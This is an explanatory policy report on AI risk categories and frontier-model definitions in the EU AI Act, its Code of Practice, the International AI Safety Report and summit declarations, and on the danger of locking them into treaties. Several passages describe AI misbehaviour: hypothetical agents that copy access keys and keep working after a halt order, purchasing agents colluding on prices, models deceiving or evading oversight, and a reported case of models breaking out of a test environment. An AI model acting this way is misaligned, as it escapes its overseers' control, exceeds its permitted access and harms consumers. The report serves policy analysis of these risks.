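# Fixing today's AI risk categories and frontier-model definitions in international agreements

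## What are risk categories and model definitions, and when would they be locked in?

Most of the international texts that governments have written about advanced AI since 2023 name some mix of the same dangers: AI helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, AI helping someone carry out a cyberattack, and people losing control of an AI system. Most also aim at the same class of models, which they call "frontier" or "general-purpose". A risk category is a named class of danger that a text uses to assign duties, money or attention. A model definition is the wording that settles which models the text covers. Outside the European Union, these categories and definitions appear mostly in declarations, scientific reports and voluntary codes, which governments can easily rewrite. If states moved them into binding agreements, they might stay in force after the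 knowledge behind them was out of date, and the agreements might miss dangers that nobody had noticed at the time of drafting.

Suppose that states sign a treaty in 2027 that obliges each of them to test "frontier models" for CBRN, cyber and loss-of-control risks. In 2030, researchers notice that AI purchasing agents from several companies have begun to fix prices together without being told to, and that the practice is spreading through food markets. If the treaty's list is closed, meaning that it covers only the three named risks, no state has a duty to test for the new danger, and a developer can refuse to give testers access for that purpose. If a general clause extends the duty to unlisted dangers, testers can start at once, though they may have to argue about whether this one is serious enough. Lawyers will also argue, perhaps successfully, that the price-fixing counts as "loss of control".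 But if the agents run on small, cheap models, the treaty does not apply under any of these readings, because it covers only frontier models.

### The models and the dangers

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The same model can draft a contract, fix a computer program and answer a chemistry question, whereas a model built only to read chest X-rays is not general-purpose. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the large language models of OpenAI, Google and Mistral as examples. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. Today's frontier models are general-purpose, but most general-purpose models are well behind the frontier. A model can also drop out of the frontier class without changing, because better models appear.

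CBRN uplift is the extra ability a model gives someone who wants a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. For example, a man with a biology degree but no laboratory experience might be trying to grow a dangerous pathogen. The uplift is close to nil if the model only repeats what is in his textbook, but it may be large if the model identifies why his cultures keep dying and what he should change.

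Cyber misuse is the use of a model to break into or damage computer systems. For example, a criminal with little skill could have a model search a hospital's network for an unrepaired flaw and write the program that exploits it. Much of the concern is about speed. A Microsoft executive told the UN Security Council in November 2026 that the median time from the discovery of a weakness to a working attack is now under 24 hours, according to EconoTimes's *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

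Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, an agent might copy its access keys to outside servers and keep working there after its operator orders it to halt. Unlike the other two dangers, loss of control does not require a person with bad intentions, so testers have to check what the model does when left alone as well as what it will do for a malicious user.

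### Two ways for a text to go wrong

Risk categories set which dangers to test for, and model definitions set which models to test. If a category is wrong, testers run the wrong tests on the right model, and the clean results give no sign that a danger was missed. If a definition leaves out a dangerous model, that model isn't tested, however good the tests are. If it includes harmless models, their developers pay for tests that protect nobody.

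People are also more likely to find an informal way around a gap in the risk categories than around a gap in the model definition. A tester who already has access to a model can investigate something odd that no list mentions, if the developer is willing, but getting access usually depends on the model meeting the definition. Interpreters can also stretch a phrase like "loss of control" further than a number, and several definitions rely on the amount of computation used in training.

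*Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, calls the underlying fault "governance misspecification". Lawmakers want to prevent some harm but need something specific to regulate, so they pick a term that stands in for the harm. The term may be a poor proxy from the start because they misunderstood the technology, or it may start out sound and stop serving their purpose as the technology changes. The review's example is American export control in the 1990s, which defined a "high-performance computer" by a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers got faster, officials updated the threshold six times within a decade, but the controls still grew less effective at keeping computing power from US adversaries.

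A vaguer term such as "frontier AI" avoids that problem, but a judge may not read it the way specialists intended. Courts in many jurisdictions give legal terms their ordinary meaning, according to the same review. Specialists also disagree about what the term means. The review found that people often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably.

The AI Act shows how quickly risk categories can become inadequate. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems into unacceptable, high and limited risk. General-purpose models fit these categories badly because a single model has many uses, and its risk depends on how someone uses it. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament added a chapter on these models before the final text appeared in July 2024. If the 2021 version had been a treaty already in force, adding that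 chapter would have required new consent from all, or at least most, of the parties.

### Which texts bind, and whom

A treaty binds the states that ratify it. The only general treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. It opened for signature in September 2024 and covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not list catastrophic dangers to test for. It is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, as Wahl explained in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including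 the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU, which is not a member state.

The AI Act is an EU regulation that binds companies placing AI on the European market, wherever they are based. Governments outside the EU have made no commitments under it, so the EU can change it without asking the United States or China. Much of the Act already applies, and its last rules take effect in August 2028.

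The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary text that turns the Act's broad duties into working steps, including a list of risks to assess. The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at its request. But according to the European Parliament briefing, only a harmonised standard gives a company a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators must start by assuming it complies. As of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any such standard for general-purpose models. American technology executives also agreed to follow a voluntary code on AI safety at a meeting hosted by President Trump in September 2026, according to the AFP story that ran as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

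Scientific reports are not binding, but they supply much of the vocabulary. The best known is the International AI Safety Report. The United Nations has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which warned in June 2026 that AI could cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users", as quoted by the UN's regional information centre in *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026). That phrase covers CBRN, cyber and loss-of-control risks without naming them, and would cover many other risks too.

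Political declarations are public commitments that do not legally bind their signers. Examples include the declarations of the AI summits since 2023 and the Paris Call of November 2026. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News story carried by allAfrica, cites a message from the French president, Emmanuel Macron, that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call by 23 November. Macron argued that companies should have to accept its principles before entering a market. If governments required this, the declaration's wording, which was not negotiated as law, would gain much of the force of law.

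No treaty like the one imagined above, which would require testing frontier models for named dangers, is in force. A multilateral framework on AI risk and a binding instrument on autonomous weapons are still proposals.

### Lock-in and ageing

A category or definition is locked in when it stays in force after the reasons for it no longer apply, because changing it is difficult or because someone can block the change. Every text about AI becomes outdated, but one that its makers can easily amend is not locked in.

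By that test, the AI Act looks fairly free of lock-in so far. On 29 May 2026, less than two years after the Act was published, the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its main purpose was to postpone several deadlines, because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. But it also extended the Act's list of banned practices, and the new prohibitions began to apply on 2 December 2026. The EU has not yet shown that it can also extend the list of dangers from general-purpose models, a change that companies and governments may resist more strongly.

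The American computer threshold was not locked in either. Officials changed it repeatedly, but it still failed because computers advanced faster than they could revise it. Making a threshold easy to amend helps little when the technology changes that quickly.

Three signs help to distinguish a category or definition that is locked in from one that is only out of date. One is how hard it is to amend, which depends on how many bodies must agree and how long that takes. The Council of Europe's convention gathered one ratification in its first two years, and an amendment that every party had to ratify would move at roughly that pace, which is slow compared with how quickly AI changes.

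Another sign is how many parties can block a change. A body that decides by majority can update a list over some members' objections, but where the rule is consensus, a single government can block the update. A government whose own companies lead in the newly worrying technology has a motive to do so. A veto can also stop a government from weakening a good rule, so an obstacle to amendment is not always a defect.

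The last sign is that institutions grow around the wording. Once a text includes the term "cyber", a safety institute (a government body that tests advanced models) hires a cyber team, companies build the matching tests, and legislators copy the term into other laws. The text can still be amended, but each of these steps gives someone a reason to resist. The convention is already tied to another law in this way. When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to private companies through the AI Act, whereas Norway declared that it would apply them to private actors itself. The EU therefore relies on the AI Act to meet part of its treaty obligation, and anyone who rewrites the Act has to consider the treaty too.

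*Concepts in advanced AI governance* connects the problem with the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, lawmakers can shape it easily but know little about its effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology and the rules around it are hard to change. Waiting therefore does not solve the drafting problem, because a state that names no dangers until the science is settled may find that companies and markets are already established.

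### The call for a framework in November 2026

For most of the time since 2023, this question was theoretical because nobody with standing had asked states for a common agreement on a short deadline. Then, on 23 November 2026, at the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop, within a year, a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent oversight. According to allAfrica, its elements include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models.

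The next day he went further in a speech to the Security Council. He asked for common baselines for frontier AI systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The baselines need a definition of a frontier system, and the methods need some agreement on which risks to evaluate. A framework that stayed at the level of principles could leave both to a later body, but one with testable duties could hardly work without them.

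The dangers he chose to name show how unsettled that agreement still is. He named AI on the battlefield, the spread of falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race between companies and states to the Security Council. He mentioned cyberspace and the life sciences in passing, as areas where military AI could amplify risks. In Bridgetown, he stressed that models can be less safe in African languages and Caribbean creoles, a problem that a test for CBRN uplift in English would miss. He also said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. Those governments did not help choose the categories that others now treat as standard.

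It is unclear whether the framework would be binding, and the prospects for a binding one look poor. The Express Tribune's report called international regulation little more than a pipe dream while the United States and China compete for the lead. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and the UN had not selected his successor when he spoke. The Bridgetown Call to Action, which the summit produced, mainly urges investment in AI capacity in poorer countries, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Leaders' interest is a more hopeful sign, as 135 of them raised concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, compared with three in 2017, according to the UN News item *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026).

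A vote two days after the summit gave an early indication of how states might negotiate. A General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes, relying on the UN's press release, counted 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), counted 42. The draft excludes military uses and would affirm the UN's role in convening countries on AI in development. It would create no testing duties, and a General Assembly resolution of this sort is only a recommendation. Even so, the United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches, and the EU objected that it was an attempt to steer a separate UN process before the substantive talks had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The draft needed only a majority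 to pass, whereas under a consensus rule any of the 57 states that opposed it could have blocked it. The full General Assembly takes it up in December.

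## Which dangers must companies assess under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act requires companies to deal with dangers from the most advanced general-purpose models, but its articles do not list those dangers. Under Article 55, each provider, meaning the company that places the model on the European market, must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". Article 3(65) defines systemic risk, the Act's preamble gives examples, and the Code of Practice contains most of the detail.

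### What makes a risk "systemic"

A systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The impact must be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build products and services on the models (the value chain).

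The harms can be almost anything, from epidemics to price-fixing by the agents in the treaty example. The main limit is the phrase "specific to". On a strict reading, a risk qualifies only if it comes from abilities that weaker models lack. Fake nude images of real people would not qualify, because small models that anyone can download already make them. A biased hiring tool probably wouldn't either, even if a company built it on a frontier model and sold it across Europe, because older models also mark down applicants for their names or dialects.

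Suppose that only the two best models can tell a novice why his pathogen cultures keep dying. That risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. If dozens of cheap models can do the same two years later, more people could cause the harm. Yet under the strict reading, a company could argue that the risk is no longer systemic, because the ability no longer sets the most advanced models apart.

The people who drafted the Code's safety chapter nevertheless favoured the strict reading. In a statement accompanying the final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called the link to frontier capabilities the "core component" of the definition. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such duties, and they asked the Commission to clarify that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

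CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, argues for a broader reading. It holds that companies should also assess old harms that a model amplifies because thousands of other products rely on it, even if the model adds no new ability. The Act's preamble gives this some support, because it describes systemic risk as increasing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. But in Article 3(65) itself, reach bears only on the size of the impact, and a risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. The strict reading fits those words better, although it means the definition's mention of fundamental rights covers little.

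### Examples borrowed from other governments

The preamble's examples are in the EU AI Act's *Recital 110*. A recital helps courts and regulators interpret a law but creates no duties of its own. This one begins with general harms such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and damage to democratic processes, and makes clear that the list is not complete. It then turns to dangers that "international approaches have so far identified":

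- deliberate misuse, and unintended problems of control
- CBRN risks
- offensive cyber capabilities
- the effects of tool use, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harmful bias and discrimination
- disinformation and harm to privacy
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting, for example, an entire city

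The words "so far" suggest that the legislators expected the list to grow. But borrowing from other governments tends to favour dangers that officials elsewhere have already agreed on. In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues list the considerations they used to choose the Code's mandatory risks. One was whether major international frameworks, such as the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct or the interim International AI Safety Report, sufficiently recognised the risk. Others were whether methods of assessing the risk existed or could reasonably be developed, and whether someone had already shown that aspects of it could be assessed. A newly noticed danger would do badly on most of these considerations.

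The drafters deleted the considerations from the next version, explaining that these might change and might depend on each company's situation. Four of the five risks chosen with the help of those considerations stayed on the list.

### The four named risks and the search for others

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, names four "specified" risks that every signatory must treat as systemic, whatever it thinks of its own model:

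- **CBRN.** The chapter covers accidents as well as attacks. A model can contribute by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, or by significantly increasing the damage they could do.
- **Loss of control.** The possible causes that the chapter names include misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication and power-seeking.
- **Cyber offence.** The chapter covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
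- **Harmful manipulation.** A model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers, for example through long conversations that the targets do not recognise as an attempt to influence them.

The company must then look for other systemic risks, starting with a list of risks that its model could pose, based on the five kinds of harm in Article 3(65). The chapter gives examples that the company "will draw upon", including discrimination, loss of privacy, threats to economic security, damage to the environment, concentration of power, and sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented. The company must also consider incidents and near misses involving similar models, and information from the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules) or the Act's panel of independent scientists.

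Next, the company analyses each risk on its list to decide which are systemic. A systemic risk must have three characteristics, which repeat the elements of the Act's definition, including the link to high-impact capabilities. Other characteristics, such as high speed, irreversibility, or the power of a few people to cause great harm, support treating a risk as systemic but are not required. The company also considers possible sources of risk, such as a model's ability to evade oversight and its tendency to collude with other AI systems.

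The Code's list of dangers is open, since a residual clause extends the duty to assess to dangers the Code does not name. This clause matters because once a company identifies an unnamed risk, it must treat it in nearly the same way as a named one. For each risk, the company must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, run state-of-the-art tests, estimate probability and severity, keep monitoring after release, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must normally also bring in independent evaluators.

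One difference is how the company sets its limits. For a specified risk, Samwald and colleagues require measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. The company must also estimate when a future model will exceed the highest tier reached so far. For a risk the company found itself, it may use another criterion if tiers are unsuitable, and it then does not need to make that estimate.

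A larger difference, earlier in the process, is that specified risks don't have to meet the definition again for each model. A company that signed the Code therefore could not drop CBRN risks merely because cheap models had caught up. Risks the company identifies itself must meet the definition each time, and the company is the first to judge whether they do.

### How the list went from six risks to four

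The mandatory list got shorter during eight months of drafting, while the duty to look for other risks got stricter.

| Version | Risks that every signatory had to assess | Duty regarding other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research and development; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Companies "may" identify more |
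| Second draft, open for comment until January 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Companies must consider a set of additional risks |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Companies must select other foreseeable risks, if these are specific to high-impact capabilities |
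| Final text, July 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Companies must compile a list, analyse it and identify the systemic risks |

Only the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, gave automated AI research its own entry. They were concerned that models doing AI research could greatly speed up AI development and lead to unpredictable new models. In the second draft, they moved this concern into "loss of human oversight". The closest they came to giving a reason was remarking, in their explanation of changes, that capabilities are not risks in themselves.

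The subject stayed on the mandatory list after that, but its scope narrowed. The final text mentions "autonomously creating or improving AI models" only as a possible cause of losing control. The first draft would have covered a case where a company's models made its research ten times faster while its staff could still direct and stop them. Under the final text, the company would have to consider this as a possible risk outside the four on the mandatory list.

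The first two drafts of the code required companies to assess the risk of discrimination. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, made it one of several risks "for potential consideration". The drafters said they wanted the mandatory list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They also thought other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws dealt better with the rest, and named the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. They described some of the risks they had removed as serious.

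CDT found gaps in each of those laws. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems. A product built on a frontier model may fall outside the regulated types of system, and even if it is a high-risk system, its maker only has to manage risks that the maker can reasonably reduce through the product's design. The maker may be unable to reduce bias that comes from the underlying model. The Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act requires no assessment of fundamental rights. Whether data protection law applies to a model depends on a case-by-case judgement about whether the model is anonymous.

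CDT also disputed the premise that discrimination has nothing to do with advanced capabilities. It cited research finding that larger language models understood African American English better but could be more prejudiced against people who used it. If that pattern is general, some discrimination would meet even the strict test, though one line of research on a single dialect is weak evidence for restoring the whole category.

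CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, also objected to the shorter list. Its signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the 5Rights Foundation, ARTICLE 19 and several academics. Another argument for the shorter list was that compliance would be easier if the Code followed safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that almost none of those frameworks seriously addressed human rights or child abuse material, and they feared that the drafters were under pressure to shrink the Code so that more companies would sign. They also reported that representatives of the Parliament and the Council who had worked on the Act had written to Virkkunen on 25 March 2025 to reject the strict reading.

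The AI company Hugging Face had objected to the choice of mandatory risks since the first draft (*EU AI Act*). But it welcomed a plan to update the Code regularly, because companies could then focus on more immediate concerns instead of having to predict technology years ahead.

The critics partly succeeded. The third draft had offered discrimination and abusive images for "potential consideration", but in the final text they are among the examples a company must draw on when it compiles its list. The critics did not get discrimination back onto the mandatory list, and a company can still conclude that it is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The EU has since addressed abusive sexual images separately, through a ban in the 2026 amending law.

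### A danger outside the four

Suppose a provider tests a new frontier model in simulated markets before release and finds that purchasing agents running on the model keep prices high by signalling to each other, though nobody told them to. The agents are easy to direct and shut down, so the provider decides that this is not loss of control.

A company would find it hard to leave the danger off its initial list, because the Code includes economic security among the examples of risks that companies must draw on and collusion between AI systems among the possible sources. The company then has to ask whether the danger is specific to high-impact capabilities, so it runs the same simulation with older models. If they collude just as readily, the company can conclude that the risk is not systemic and stop assessing it. The company must describe its identification process to the AI Office, but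 the Code does not expressly require it to give a reason for each risk it rejected.

If only the new model can keep prices high for long, the company has to continue the assessment. It might write a scenario in which several supermarket chains use the agents to buy milk, then estimate how likely that is and how much shoppers would lose. Capability tiers may not suit a risk that depends on how many agents interact, so the company could instead set a maximum price rise in the simulated markets. If the results exceed that limit, it has to hold the model back or restrict access, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. When it releases the model, it normally has to give the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

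If the company did nothing, the AI Office could make it act. The Office can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Someone would have to notice the problem first, and the Commission has opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from the public and from businesses that build on a model. The AI Office could also send the company evidence of collusion, which the company would have to consider when compiling its list.

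The company's best defence would be that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. This dispute concerns the Act as well as the Code, so it would arise even if the company had never signed the Code. A dispute over CBRN uplift would more likely be about whether the tests were good enough, since a signatory has already accepted that it must assess that risk.

### Who decides what counts

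CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Act as relatively vague about what it means in practice to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. The Code fills in many of the steps, but CSET pointed out that each provider still decides how much risk is acceptable. Providers must set their limits in advance, which makes it harder to loosen them just before a profitable release. They need to publish summaries of their work only in limited circumstances, so outsiders have little chance to question their choices.

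For risks outside the four, the provider also decides whether the risk counts at all. The joint letter complained that the third draft had replaced a process of investigating and discovering risks with an optional selection by the companies. It added that outside evaluators would be of limited help because they would examine only the risks the provider had identified. The final text requires a more structured search, but evaluators still start from the provider's selection.

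The drafters replied that a more exact list would also be more rigid. In the third draft, they wrote that leaving room for additional risks "avoids locking in an inappropriately small set of systemic risks" at a time of high uncertainty. In the final chapter, they ask readers to interpret its terms in light of their purpose, so that it stays useful as AI changes. A vague phrase such as "society as a whole" can cover dangers that nobody had thought of in 2025.

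This addresses the complaint about vagueness better than the complaint about who decides. The definition is much more open about the kind of harm than about its cause, and the provider makes the first judgement on both. A provider has a commercial reason to find that a new danger is not specific to its model's advanced capabilities. The success of the residual clause will therefore depend heavily on how often the AI Office questions such findings.

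### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller companies, and the safety chapter is relevant only to the few that develop the most advanced models. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only that chapter. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. These companies must still comply with the Act if they place such advanced models on the European market, but they can show compliance in other ways.

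The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

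In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Benifei also urged the Office to use its powers more actively. By October, the Commission faced wider criticism over the slow pace and the resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Virkkunen said at a conference that the EU would keep enforcing its rules while it sought an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance.

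In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Such incidents fit easily under cyber offence or loss of control, so they do not show how the Office would handle a danger outside the four on the mandatory list. On 16 November, the Office also presented a review of recent technical developments, including automated AI research, to the Act's advisory forum. The Office is therefore tracking automated AI research, which lost its separate place on the mandatory list almost two years earlier.

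## Which dangers do the International AI Safety Report and the summit declarations name?

The EU took many of its examples of systemic risk from "international approaches", of which there were few in 2023. Legislators were still negotiating the AI Act when governments met that November at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI safety summit. The governments issued a declaration and commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, and later drafters have borrowed from both.

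### The eight dangers in the 2026 report

The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), sorts the risks of general-purpose AI by how the harm comes about. Malicious use covers harm that somebody intends, and malfunctions cover unintended harm from systems that go wrong. What the report calls systemic risks result from the widespread use of capable AI across society and the economy, and can arise even if every system works as designed.

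The International AI Safety Report covers four dangers under malicious use. The first is that criminals use AI-generated content for scams, blackmail and sexual images of people who have not consented. The second is that propagandists can use such content to change people's beliefs. In experiments it has worked as well as content written by people, though its use for this purpose was not yet widespread. The third is cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. The fourth is biological and chemical weapons. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The report has no separate section on radiological and nuclear weapons, although the EU's Code of Practice groups all four kinds of weapon into one mandatory risk.

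The report lists two malfunctions, unreliability and loss of control. An unreliable system invents facts, writes faulty code or gives bad advice, and an unreliable agent may cause damage before anyone can step in. The report defines loss of control more strictly than usual, requiring that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends before December 2025, judged that systems at the time were not capable of this.

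That definition suits a forecast better than a legal duty. Suppose an agent copies its access keys to outside servers and keeps working for two days after its operator orders it to halt, until engineers cancel the keys. This event does not meet the definition, because the engineers always had a way to regain control. If a treaty required states to report "loss of control" in this sense, it would cover only the cases that nobody knew how to end.

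The systemic risks are disruption of the labour market and threats to human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. They define autonomy as people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Their evidence of threats to it includes people trusting a system's answers without checking them, and a small share of users of AI "companion" apps becoming lonelier.

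### What the 2026 edition left out

The previous *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) named thirteen dangers. Six of them no longer have their own sections in the 2026 edition: bias, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, environmental damage, loss of privacy and copyright infringement. The only new section is on human autonomy. Two other sections became broader. "Harm to individuals through fake content" now includes other criminal activity, and "manipulation of public opinion" became "influence and manipulation". The 2025 edition described loss of control as a set of "hypothetical future scenarios", while the 2026 edition calls them just scenarios.

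The International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope after a consultation to concentrate on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because policymakers have the least evidence about them. It leaves broader social concerns to other efforts, including the UN's scientific panel on AI.

So the sections missing from the 2026 contents page do not mean that the dangers have receded. In 2025, Bengio listed biased outputs and privacy violations among the harms already well established. Copying the 2026 contents page into a treaty annex would turn an editorial choice about scope into a legal judgement about what is dangerous.

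The handover to the UN panel is also incomplete, because the panel appears not to have published a list of risk categories yet. Its thematic brief of 22 November 2026 is about helping countries build AI capacity and, according to allAfrica, stresses the value of testing systems in a country's own languages. The drafters of the EU's Code took discrimination off their mandatory list because they thought other laws dealt with it better, and the International AI Safety Report also left bias to another body.

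The omission of market concentration is harder to explain. In 2025, Bengio warned that if banks and hospitals all relied on a few general-purpose systems, a single bug could make them fail at the same time. That danger grows as the most capable models spread, so it could easily count as emerging. A footnote in the 2026 edition lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of omitted topics, but not market concentration. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in his foreword that the report covers concentration of power, but no section has that title.

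The three main categories, by contrast, remained after the revision. This might matter for a treaty, as the purchasing agents that fix food prices show. Nobody intended the harm, and each agent may have done what its owner wanted, which was to trade profitably. The harm came from many companies using such agents at once, which makes it a systemic risk in the report's sense, but it is neither a labour-market effect nor a threat to human autonomy. A treaty that used only the report's three broad categories would therefore cover the agents, while one that listed the report's eight dangers might not.

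The first version of the report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), was more explicit about its gaps. Its section on malicious use warned that there were other risks and that new ones might emerge, and it included some that might not be serious, for completeness. The report also separated risks from "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that contribute to several risks and don't fit naturally in a list of dangers. One example would be a rush to release models before testers have finished, which makes every kind of accident and misuse more likely.

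### Conflicting meanings of "systemic risk"

Treaty drafters should be careful with the word "systemic" because, as Bengio and colleagues note, the AI Act uses it differently from the International AI Safety Report. Under the Act, a systemic risk must come from the special capabilities of the most advanced models, so CBRN uplift is a typical example. In the report, CBRN uplift would count as malicious use, and a typical systemic risk is the loss of office jobs.

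If a treaty obliged developers to "assess and mitigate systemic risks" and adopted the International AI Safety Report's meaning of the term, OpenAI would have to assess AI's effects on employment. Those effects depend on the decisions of thousands of employers, and OpenAI could do little to mitigate them. The treaty would not require it to check whether its model can help someone grow a pathogen. EU negotiators who thought they were exporting the AI Act would have agreed to almost the opposite. If the treaty left the term undefined, each government could choose the meaning that burdened its own companies least.

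The non-binding *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), better known as the Paris Call, already uses the term "systemic risks" twice without defining it. Governments and companies signed the declaration in November 2026, and the Dutch government has published it. One passage refers to "cascading systemic risks", which is close to what financial regulators mean by the term, a failure that sets off other failures. In the other, governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers who raise concerns about systemic risks.

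Suppose an engineer has seen her employer hide bad results from a bioweapons test. She would qualify under the EU's meaning but not the report's, and under the financial meaning she would have to argue that the harm could spread. The signatories include governments inside and outside the EU, so they may not assume the same meaning. In a treaty, the choice of meaning could decide whether her employer was allowed to dismiss her.

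### Bletchley and Seoul

The first summit's text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), names intentional misuse and unintended problems of control as two sources of serious harm from frontier AI. The governments were especially concerned about "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and about AI amplifying risks such as disinformation. The words "such as" show that both lists are only examples. An earlier paragraph says that bias, fairness and privacy need attention, but treats them separately from the dangers of frontier AI.

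Twenty-eight countries and the EU took part, including the United States and China, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The declaration allows for "classifications and categorisations of risk based on national circumstances", so each country could draw up its own categories, and the participants did not try to agree on a single set.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced three texts. The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which refers to a "broad range of risks" but names no particular danger.

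The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), issued the next day, was far more specific. It described two kinds of severe risk. A model might meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Ministers from 27 countries, including the United States, and an EU representative signed the statement, but China did not.

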